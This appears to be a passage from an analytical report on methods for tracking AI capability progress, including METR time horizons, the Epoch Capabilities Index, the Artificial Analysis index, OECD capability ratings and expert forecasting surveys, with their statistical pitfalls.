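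The gap between the two kinds of work may come from how models are trained. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and much harder where success is vague or takes months to become clear, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. METR's earlier tasks all had automatic scoring, so they were the kind of work developers can most easily train for. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. An assessment that covers these tasks will need expert graders and a way to keep their standards the same from year to year.

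### Are the tasks too tidy?

The most common criticism of METR's chart is that its tasks are unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, bases much of his case on a list of differences that METR's own researchers drew up. The tasks are scored automatically, which leaves little room for value judgements. They involve no other agents for a model to cooperate or compete with. Few require careful use of limited resources, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. Witkin concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

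METR accepts most of the premises. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real economic work and reports that agents did worse on the messier ones. In follow-up research, agents also did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. In its defence, METR says that the horizon measures progress on a defined set of tasks, and that it never claimed an eight-hour horizon would allow AI to automate eight-hour jobs.

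That is a good answer to the charge that the chart overstates what models can do today, but a less convincing defence of the trend. If real work were always ten times harder for a model than a test task of the same length, the horizon in real work would be ten times shorter but would double just as fast. The trend is misleading only if the gap changes. The gap could well be growing, because developers have strong reasons to train models on tasks that a program can score. Data from inside AI companies suggest that it is large, as Naam argues using figures such as those in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), though workplace data have their own problems.

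Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. The description of the group supports his objection, since few programmers have attended a top-100 university. ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests that this affects the estimates in hours a good deal but has little effect on the doubling time, unless the people who did the long tasks differed systematically from those who did the short ones.

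### Does half the time count as success?

Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but finds the measure built on them strange. He questions both using human time to measure difficulty and setting the success rate at 50%. The second objection clearly matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model is ready for use, since work such as bookkeeping requires a much higher success rate.

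METR gives practical reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and short tasks are difficult to design and to time. For example, the curve for Opus 4.5 puts its 99% horizon at about 7 seconds. Errors in the tasks would also matter more, because even a perfect model could not reach 99% if faults made 2% of the short tasks impossible.

METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If β is the same for all models, this is bound to happen, because the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β:

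80% horizon = 50% horizon × 2^(−1.386/β)

If β is the same for every model, the 50% and 80% horizons form parallel lines on a logarithmic chart, and the doubling time is the same at both thresholds. In METR's main method, however, β can differ between models. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Taken literally, these results mean the model improved on long tasks without becoming more reliable on short ones.

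They may also be partly noise. Alexander Barry of METR tried fitting one β for all models, and this version predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's main method. Nguyen and Fithian confirm this on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. A common β would give steadier estimates, but it would also make the 80% line a fixed fraction of the 50% line, so an assessment could no longer present the 80% line as a separate check. A better way to show reliability separately would be to print the share of tasks of a given length, such as one hour, that each year's best model completes.

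### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Marcus's other objection is that human time may be a poor measure of difficulty for AI. This is partly an empirical question, and Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested it in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models.

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this with a flexible curve, called a spline, which can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others:

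ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, β is the same for all models, and f is the spline, which converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The spline cannot decrease as human time increases, but the data otherwise determine its shape. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to METR's with a common β.

They also built a fuller version from item response theory (IRT), a type of statistical model that places test-takers' abilities and the difficulties of questions on one scale. In this version, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, but can be higher or lower than that of other tasks of the same length. Related tasks may share part of this deviation, and the version no longer treats repeated attempts by one model as independent evidence.

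In both versions, longer tasks are harder overall, which supports METR's basic idea. But f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Outside this range, the curve is close to the straight line METR assumes.

Equal multiples of time therefore do not represent equal gains in capability. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's logarithmic chart, but the second requires a much larger improvement. The estimates change most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from around the time of GPT-4, and some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same.

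Nguyen and Fithian's versions did better than the method with a common β on all 12 measures of accuracy, calculated on tasks not used in the fit. For most individual models, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. METR had earlier tried splines without success, probably because it fitted a separate spline for each model and so had too little data for each curve.

The paper does not claim that this undermines the exponential trend, and one of its results suggests the opposite. Plotting each model's ability, α, instead of its horizon, and stretching the scale to match METR's, puts the points almost exactly on METR's chart (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line method seems to average over the flat stretch and, in effect, plots ability with hours as labels. This is reassuring for judging whether progress has sped up, because steps on this ability scale are closer to equal than steps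 in human time. The time labels are less trustworthy, especially between 2 and 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that nobody knows whether the relationship stays straight beyond 30 hours. If f were flat between, say, 50 and 200 hours, a small gain in ability could make the length of task a model can complete appear to double twice. If f were steep there, real progress would look like stagnation. A chart of each task's difficulty for AI against its human time would reveal either problem, and an assessment should ask for one whenever METR adds longer tasks.

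When researchers extend the method to a new field, the relationship between human time and AI success has to hold there too. METR found only a weak link on tasks that involve understanding videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite 2026 work by Matthias Mertens and others that found a weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Researchers can still calculate a horizon in such fields, but it is a poor guide to which tasks a model will complete.

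### A separate horizon for cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute has applied METR's idea to cybersecurity, using its own tasks and test runs. Its cyber horizon is the length of cyber task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. A sudden improvement in hacking would show directly in the institute's series but might barely change METR's horizon, because METR's suite mixes cyber tasks with programming and machine learning.

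A second series also guards against mistakes specific to one organisation. If a fault in METR's long tasks made its trend too steep, that fault would not affect the institute's results. The assessment should compare the two series by doubling time rather than by task length in hours, because an hour of expert work on a cyber task need not be as hard for a model as an hour of programming. If both doubling times shortened in the same year, that would be much stronger evidence of acceleration than if only one did.

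Like the method itself, the institute's series is sensitive to the harness. The institute once gained nearly 10 points from better software. If that gain came on tasks at a model's horizon, raising success from 50% to 60%, the horizon would double with a β of 0.41. Because a modest percentage gain from a new harness could add a whole doubling to the series, the institute would need to rerun some older models with the new software to separate its effect from progress in AI.

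## Indices that combine many benchmarks

An index that combines many benchmarks is easier to maintain than METR's time horizon, because researchers can add harder tests as the old ones saturate and put all the results on one scale. METR now publishes such an index, MCI, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is older and better documented. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, and its code is public.

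### One scale for models and tests

A simple average of whatever tests a model happens to have taken would favour models that took easy ones. The ECI avoids this by estimating the capability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from item response theory:

performance = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model should score 50%, and α is the slope of the benchmark's S-curve.

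Epoch illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the first version of ARC-AGI. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

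The steeper test separates similar models better, but only over a narrow range of capability. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, their scores rise from 20% to 80% in about eleven months on a test like ARC-AGI, and in two and a half years on one like WeirdML.

### How the scale gets past a saturated test

Suppose model A has a score only on an old test, model C only on a new, harder one, and model B on both. For simplicity, let both tests have a slope of 0.2 and the old one a difficulty of 100.

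| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 100 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 110 |
| C | Not taken | 73% | 125 |

A's score of 50% puts it level with the old test, at 100. B's 88% on the old test puts it 10 points higher, at 110. B's 12% on the new test puts it 10 points below that test, so the new test's difficulty is 120. C's 73% puts it 5 points above the new test, at 125. So C is 25 points ahead of A, although they took no test in common. On the old test C would have scored about 99%, and so would any model better than C.

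The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B, the only model that took both tests. Without it, the new test could have a difficulty of 105 or 150 and the formula would fit the scores equally well. Extreme scores are almost as serious a problem. If B had scored around 50% on the old test, one more percentage point would have raised its capability by 0.2, whereas going from 98% to 99% raises it by 3.5. The new test's difficulty and C's capability would then rise by the same 3.5 points, which is equivalent to three months of progress at the frontier.

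Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use. Its version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few scores connect the public data with Anthropic's benchmarks, so Anthropic's values are not comparable with the public ones.

Overlap also helps little if the best models are near the ceiling of every test they share, since the difference between 98% and 99% may be due to chance. Faulty questions make this worse, because the formula assumes that every score can reach 100%. On a test with a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 99.8%. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, the model will score 94.8%, which corresponds to a capability of 134.5. Results on harder tests would correct part of the error.

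Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, suspect that it overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models still score close to zero on them.

### The current fit

Ho and colleagues estimated the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched the observed scores. The ECI now uses a Bayesian model, which estimates how plausible each possible value is. An AI model's ECI is the average of its plausible values, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or training compute, so the index's steady rise over time is not built into the method.

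Real scores scatter around the formula's predictions. Epoch estimates the amount of scatter separately for each benchmark and assumes that it shrinks towards 0% and 100%:

standard deviation = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's standard deviation when the expected score is 50%. If σ is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation falls to about 2 percentage points at an expected score of 99%. A high score still measures capability less precisely, because the curve is so flat near the top. With a slope of 0.2, a capability estimate from a single score has a standard error of about 2 points on the capability scale if the score is 50%, and about 10 if it is 99%.

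Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after normalisation, are between 10% and 90%. If a model qualifies, its other scores count too. Ho and colleagues had required four scores of any size. The stricter rule excludes index values based on saturated tests, but it could delay a very strong model's result until someone has run the model on four tests that are hard enough.

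The formula determines only the relative distances between models, so Epoch has to choose the scale's starting point and the size of a unit. It does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no credible intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

The intervals are wide for recent models. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has an ECI of 162.5 and an interval of 159.3 to 165.8, which spans more than five months of progress. GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are all within 1.5 points of it, so nobody can tell from the index which of the four is best. But the difference between two models can be more certain than their separate intervals suggest, because an error in a benchmark's difficulty shifts the scores of all the models tested on it in the same direction. An assessment that reports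 a yearly gain should include the interval for the gain itself, requested from Epoch.

### Why old scores change

Epoch AI points out that, because it estimates everything together, one new result can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. In the example above, suppose a fourth model takes both tests and its scores imply that the tests are 16 points apart, not 20. The best compromise between the two estimates is about 18, so C's score drops from 125 to 123.

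Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 also affects the distances between other models. If new data increase the estimated distance between these two models by 10%, their scores stay the same and all other distances shrink by about 9%. A yearly gain of 14 points then becomes 12.7, even if there is no new information about that year's models.

Changes in method can have larger effects. In 2025, the index had a separate score for each setting of a model, such as GPT-5 with medium or high reasoning effort. Aigazine reported that early in 2026 Epoch began giving each model one score, based on its strongest results across all settings. Epoch has also adopted the Bayesian fit and added new models and benchmarks.

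The next table compares two editions. The older values come from an Epoch AI explanatory page that covers models up to September 2025, and the newer ones come from Epoch AI's 2026 table. Where the older edition lists several settings, the table shows the highest score.

| Model | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.69 | 126.19 | +0.50 |
| o1 | 140.83 | 142.67 | +1.84 |
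| o3 | 144.25 | 147.06 | +2.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.24 | 145.84 | −0.40 |
| Grok 4 | 145.90 | 146.91 | +1.01 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.87 | 140.58 | +5.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 140.63 | 144.44 | +3.81 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.00 | Fixed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.50 | 146.93 | +4.43 |

These revisions are large enough to reverse a conclusion about the pace of progress. OpenAI released o1, o3 and GPT-5 at intervals of about four months. In the 2025 edition, the gain from o1 to o3 was 3.4 points and the gain from o3 to GPT-5 was 5.8, so progress seemed to be speeding up. In the 2026 edition, the same gains were 4.4 and 2.9, so progress seemed to be slowing down.

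Each credible interval covers only the uncertainty within one method and one set of data, so it does not account for the changes in both between editions. The newer interval for o3 implies a gap to GPT-5 of 1.5 to 4.7 points, which excludes the older edition's 5.8.

How much each change contributed is unclear. Combining settings should mainly raise the scores of models that users can run at several levels of reasoning, such as o3 and the Claude models. But Kimi K2's score rose the most, and the older edition lists only one setting for it, so new data or the new fit must explain at least its rise.

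An assessment that compares models should use scores that Epoch published on the same date. In the 2026 edition, Claude Fable 5 is 15.6 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Subtracting the Sonnet score published in 2025 instead would give a gap of 20.0 points and overstate progress by almost four months.

### How well the method performed in tests

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues published their tests of the original version, which used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing.

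In one test, Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with a measure from outside their data, METR's time horizon. They fitted a line between capability and time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) for about 60% of the models that had both, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The predictions had an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect accuracy. Most single benchmarks did worse, with a median of 0.62. This supports the index, although any two measures that rise over time will agree to some extent.

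The paper also estimates frontier progress at 0.55 units a year on its own scale, or about 13 ECI points a year. Extending this rate to October 2028 and converting the result to a time horizon gives a forecast of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. So far the forecast looks slightly low. In the 2026 edition, the frontier gained 12.5 points in the ten months after GPT-5, which is above the forecast of about 11 but within the paper's range.

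Ho and colleagues made the same kind of forecast from data up to September 2024, and it was also a little low. They chose that date as a hard case because the first reasoning models appeared that month and progress then sped up. A straight line can't predict such a speed-up, but it might help analysts notice one soon after it starts.

To test how soon their method would detect an acceleration, Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which models suddenly began to improve twice as fast. They scored each simulated model on a random quarter of the available benchmarks and added random noise to the scores. A program then fitted two connected straight lines to the best models, chose the most likely date for the bend, and reported an acceleration if the second line was sufficiently steeper than the first. With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up, the program detected the change within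 two to three months. Detection took longer if only a quarter of the models sped up, but noisier scores delayed it the most.

However, the program reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. If a real acceleration occurred in one year out of five and the program detected every one, about 30 of its roughly 50 alarms over 100 years would be false. The simulations also favoured the method, because they generated the scores with the same kind of formula that the index assumes. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. On real data, it found that growth was 1.95 times as fast from April 2024 as before, just under their threshold of 2.

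### One number for several skills

A single score can describe models well only if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. This is broadly true of language models, but there are consistent exceptions. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

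Greg Burnham, also at Epoch, looked for such patterns in almost the same data. He found that two dimensions explained most of the variation in scores. The main one was close to the ECI. He called the other "Claudiness" because models with high values were strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics, a combination typical of Claude models.

This can affect a series even if every model's score is correct. The frontier line follows whichever model has the highest ECI, which may be a model that is strong in mathematics one year and one that is strong in programming the next. The line then rises smoothly, though the best available performance in mathematics may have hardly changed.

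Epoch publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, on the same scale as its general index. If a model scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, its mathematics results are those Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 160. A model can get a score in a field from only two benchmarks, so some of these scores are based on very little data.

Researchers outside Epoch have estimated four skills at once: solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, completing long practical tasks, and answering the kind of question found in older tests. They also placed groups of people on the same scales. Most people do very well on visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank both people and models correctly.

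The version with four skills predicted missing scores much better than a single index did, but it needed more data than exist. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of skills until the researchers added assumptions. One was that each new model in a family probably improves on the one before it. That is sensible for ranking models with few scores, but an assessment of how much models have improved would be assuming some of the improvement it is meant to measure.

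### Who chooses the tests

Any index depends on the tests that go into it. Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random selection of benchmarks. The yearly gain was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units, or about 10 to 15 ECI points. The upward trend is therefore secure, but a change in the yearly gain from 13 points to 15 could result from a different choice of tests.

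The researchers also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to prominent tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers had publicly reported than on those they had not, a difference equivalent to two to three months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

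Dropping benchmarks at random cannot reveal a bias that most of them share. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to check for correctness.

A bigger difficulty for a trend series is that the mix of tests changes over time. Suppose models gain 20 points a year in mathematics and 5 in writing. An index that gives both equal weight will rise by 12.5 points a year. If benchmark makers then concentrate on mathematics until it makes up 80% of the index, the index will rise by 17 points a year, even though models are improving at the same rate in each subject.

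Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suggests that something similar may explain part of the acceleration in 2024. Reasoning models appeared that year, along with many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. He estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. He suspects that METR's horizon has a similar distortion, because its longer tasks also separate reasoning models more sharply than its shortest ones. If so, the agreement between the two measures would be weaker evidence than it seems.

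Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, and that seems right. Steeper slopes could mean that newer benchmarks contain questions closer in difficulty, which the formula is designed to handle. WeirdML, which kept the same tasks throughout, shows no acceleration, as Lewis would expect, but it is only one test. Epoch could check the idea by refitting the index with only the benchmarks that existed before the first reasoning models. Many of those benchmarks are now close to saturation, so the check would work best for 2024 and early 2025.

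### Are the points all the same size?

Epoch intends each one-point increase in the ECI to represent the same gain in capability, but Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps like this. If he is right, "points per year" measures how fast the index rises, but not necessarily how fast AI improves.

The size of each step comes from the S-shaped curve in the formula. With a slope of 1, that curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% worth two. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the second rise is worth only 1.65 times as much as the first. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the curve with this line, and it predicted missing scores equally well, so the data cannot settle which is correct.

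Lewis considers the effect of this choice of curve fairly small. ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so another curve would not change the overall results much. It could still change the gap between two successive models, which matters when comparing one year with the next.

He thinks it matters more that skill at answering benchmark questions is not the same as capability. He compares this to football, where running speed is measured in equal units and faster players are better, all else being equal, but nobody would say that a player's ability rises in proportion to speed. IQ has a similar weakness. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because psychologists defined the scale that way, and they have no independent evidence that the two differences in intelligence are the same.

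The same progress can look very different on another scale. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady growth in the ECI means exponential growth in the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 5 points higher on the ECI than Claude Opus 4.5, which is about four months of ordinary progress, and its time horizon is 719 minutes, compared with 293 for Claude Opus 4.5. As Lewis points out, this gain in minutes was larger than all previous gains combined.

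People's impressions also do not establish whether a unit represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. On the paper's scale, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1, yet many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that several strong models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made GPT-5 less surprising, and they also point to their limited data on GPT-3. A unit may instead represent a smaller improvement at the top of the scale.

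Some useful comparisons do not need equal steps, such as how long one group of developers takes to reach a score that another group has already reached. In the 2026 edition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130 in June 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 became the first Chinese model to pass that score six months later. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed it eight months later. Both lags could be wrong by several months because the credible intervals are wide. They may also be too short, since Epoch sees some evidence that the makers of openly available models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks.

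Lewis's objection is harder to answer for the pace of the frontier itself. The frontier passes each part of the scale only once, so a comparison of its speed in 2024 and 2026 always involves different parts. An assessment can still publish the pace if it labels the figure "index points per year" and does not claim acceleration from that figure alone.

### An average whose contents change

The ranking firm Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of scores on tests that the firm runs itself. Every model in a given version of the index is scored on the same tests, so the firm doesn't need to estimate how difficult each test is, and readers can see how much each one contributes. But an average of percentages flattens as scores approach the maximum, just as a single benchmark does, and the firm has to replace tests as they saturate.

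Replacing a test changes what a given score means. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 61 to 53 when Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3 of the index in September 2026. If a model scores 95% on one of ten equally weighted tests and 15% on the harder test that replaces it, that swap alone lowers its average by 8 points. In the ECI, the harder test would get a higher difficulty, and the model's score might hardly change.

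Comparing scores from different versions can reverse a ranking. A later model with 58 on version 4.3 would be 5 points better than Astra, but a reader who remembered Astra's earlier 61 would think it 3 points worse. Careful readers can at least tell from the version number that the two scores are not comparable. To turn the index into a trend series, Artificial Analysis would have to run each new set of tests on older models too, while those models are still available.

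## Surveys and ratings by experts

An index can only combine existing scores, and some abilities have hardly any. The OECD found relatively few benchmarks that address the full complexity of social interaction, and no comprehensive benchmark for creativity. To cover such abilities, assessors have to ask experts in the field.

Experts can rate what AI systems do now or forecast what they will do later. Ratings are rough measurements of current capabilities, and an assessment can report them alongside the time horizon or the ECI. Forecasts measure expectations, which can change because AI has advanced or because experts have changed their minds about how much work remains.

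### Nine abilities on five-level scales

The most developed ratings are the AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD released in June 2025. They cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge, vision, object handling, and robotic intelligence. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical report, and another 25 reviewed it.

Each ability has a scale from 1 (problems AI solved long ago) to 5 (everything people can do). On the language scale, keyword search is level 1. A level 3 system reliably understands and produces meaning, and a level 5 system can learn any language from a small amount of text and has a command of tone and humour.

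To place AI on a scale, the experts look for the highest level at which it performs reliably. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, they use formal tests, competitions and studies of individual systems where these exist, and their own judgement where they don't. They rely most on judgement for the upper levels of the scale.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* places AI systems as of November 2024 at level 3 for language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and at level 2 for the other five abilities. The OECD attributes this narrow range partly to how it built the scales, with past achievements at the bottom and unsolved problems at the top. A 3 for vision and a 2 for problem solving therefore don't mean that AI sees better than it solves problems.

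The rule for assigning levels is ambiguous, which could distort a series of ratings over time. According to one chapter, a system must have most aspects of a level, but according to another, it should have all of them. The experts placed large language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language and gave them a 3 because the models met most of the criteria, though they would have received a 2 under the stricter rule.

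Each OECD rating is also based on the best AI system of any kind. For creativity, the OECD gives AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, as its example of level 3 and puts typical language models at level 2. In problem solving, the level 2 systems are specialised planning programs, while language models are closer to level 1 in the kinds of problems they can handle. Language models could therefore gain a whole level in either ability without changing the published rating. An assessment of frontier models would need a separate rating for general-purpose systems.

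### Can five levels register a year's change?

The OECD planned its first update of the indicators for early 2026. That year, its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described them as a beta version and listed updating them as a priority. In June, the project page for *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* featured a measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, but no new ratings.

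*The OECD AI exposure measure* compares the indicators with what each occupation requires, to help governments think about the next 5 to 10 years. If it uses the published ratings, its starting point is AI as it stood in late 2024. The experts considered an early version of o1 but found it too brittle to justify changing their rating for problem solving. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* leaves later reasoning models to the next edition.

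Without a second edition, nobody can say how fast the ratings move, but a simple calculation suggests that one year is too short to detect a change in the pace of progress. If each of the nine scales had a one in five chance of rising a level in any year, independently of the others, about two ratings would rise in a typical year. If progress doubled in speed, the average would be 3.6, but there would still be a 23% chance of two or fewer rises. The levels are also ordinal, so two rises in one year need not represent more progress than one rise in another.

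The OECD could measure AI capabilities more finely with its existing scales by publishing a level for each dimension. The language scale combines six dimensions, including reasoning and the number of languages a system can handle, so separate levels would provide 24 possible steps instead of four. The social interaction scale has seven dimensions and the problem-solving scale has four.

Some of the scales are also inconsistent with each other. AI should overcome hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, by level 3 on the critical thinking scale but only by level 5 on the knowledge scale. The OECD says it may have to harmonise the scales. Doing so would improve the indicators but could change ratings without any change in AI, so it would be best to do it before the series starts.

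The OECD also planned a monthly expert survey starting in 2026, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists. Such a survey could detect changes between editions, particularly in abilities that public benchmarks do not cover.

### Two wordings, 56 years apart

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers who publish machine-learning papers four times since 2016. In its best-known question, the group asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asks when all occupations will be fully automatable. The table gives the year by which respondents thought each had a 50% chance of happening.

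| Fieldwork | Respondents | Machines better at every task | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the results of the latest survey. It gives the answer to the HLMI question as 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, implies that the 2022 answer was 2060.

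In the latest survey, the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations are 56 years apart, although one would expect them to be similar because an occupation is a collection of tasks. The researchers say they do not know why, though differences in definition and framing probably contribute. The gap was more than a century in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, the date for tasks moved about 18 years closer and the date for occupations moved 66 years closer. An assessment should print both dates, because either one alone would reflect the question's wording as well as the field's opinion.

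The respondents also changed. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, as the 2016 survey had, while the latest survey drew on six venues. The latest survey's organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and excluded those from people invited by mistake.

The median changed most between 2022 and 2023, when the number of respondents nearly quadrupled. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones, so wording is unlikely to explain the change. Recalculating the later medians for NeurIPS and ICML authors alone would show how much of the change came from the wider sample.

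The mix of people invited to the survey is also changing, though less obviously. Frontier AI companies publish less in these venues than they used to, and the organisers think these companies' researchers are probably under-represented. If that continues, the survey will include fewer and fewer of the people who see new models first.

The results also arrive late. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. If time horizons double every four months, they double about five times in those 21 months. The survey can show how expert opinion has shifted over a decade, but not what experts think this year.

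Comparisons with other surveys are even less reliable. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012–13 in which experts saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by about 2040–2050. The respondents and the question were different from those in the latest AI Impacts survey, so the similar answers do not show that opinion is unchanged. AI Impacts makes a similar point about a 2019 follow-up to its own survey, whose organisers reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI.

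### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow opinion more closely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). The project is to run for three years.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The organisers stopped collecting answers on 15 September 2025 and published the results eight weeks later. The largest group of experts was the 97 who do research at policy think tanks, followed by 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 professionals from industry. This mix suits questions about AI's effects on society. For questions about what models can do, an assessment should also report the answers of the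 computer scientists and industry professionals separately, since they make up only 43% of the experts.

LEAP includes questions that resolve soon, so the Forecasting Research Institute can check its panel's accuracy. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. The FrontierMath forecast cited in the International AI Safety Report was also too low, since by 2026 models appear to have passed the level forecast for 2030.

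Experts' tendency to underestimate AI progress would do little harm to year-to-year comparisons if it stayed constant. But experts learn from their mistakes, and if they correct several years of underestimates at once, their forecasts will jump, and readers could mistake the correction for a sudden advance in AI. The evidence of underestimation comes mainly from benchmarks, because benchmark questions resolve quickly while questions about jobs or scientific discovery take years, so it is unclear how far the bias extends to other areas.

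When a question has no objective answer, LEAP can settle it by asking the panel later what happened. Forecasts on these questions are easy to misread. If respondents predict that 30% of the panel will eventually describe progress as rapid, they may all be certain that 30% will hold that view, so the figure is not their estimate of the chance of rapid progress. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* say that the institute revised its first report after an error involving a question of this kind.

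A summary can also lose important detail. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to the institute's account of when superforecasters expect AI to beat them on a forecasting benchmark, and argues that the full report is more nuanced. Good Judgment sells the work of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer. Publishing the whole distribution of answers would let readers judge such disputes themselves.

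### Questions whose wording never changes

The forecasting website Metaculus has had two questions about general AI open since 2020. Anyone can submit a forecast and update it at any time, so the site has a dated record of the community's median. Because the criteria are fixed, a change in that median cannot come from a change in the questions' wording.

The easier question is when a single system will be able to pass a text-based Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, score 90% on a language puzzle called the Winograd Schema Challenge, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The harder question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

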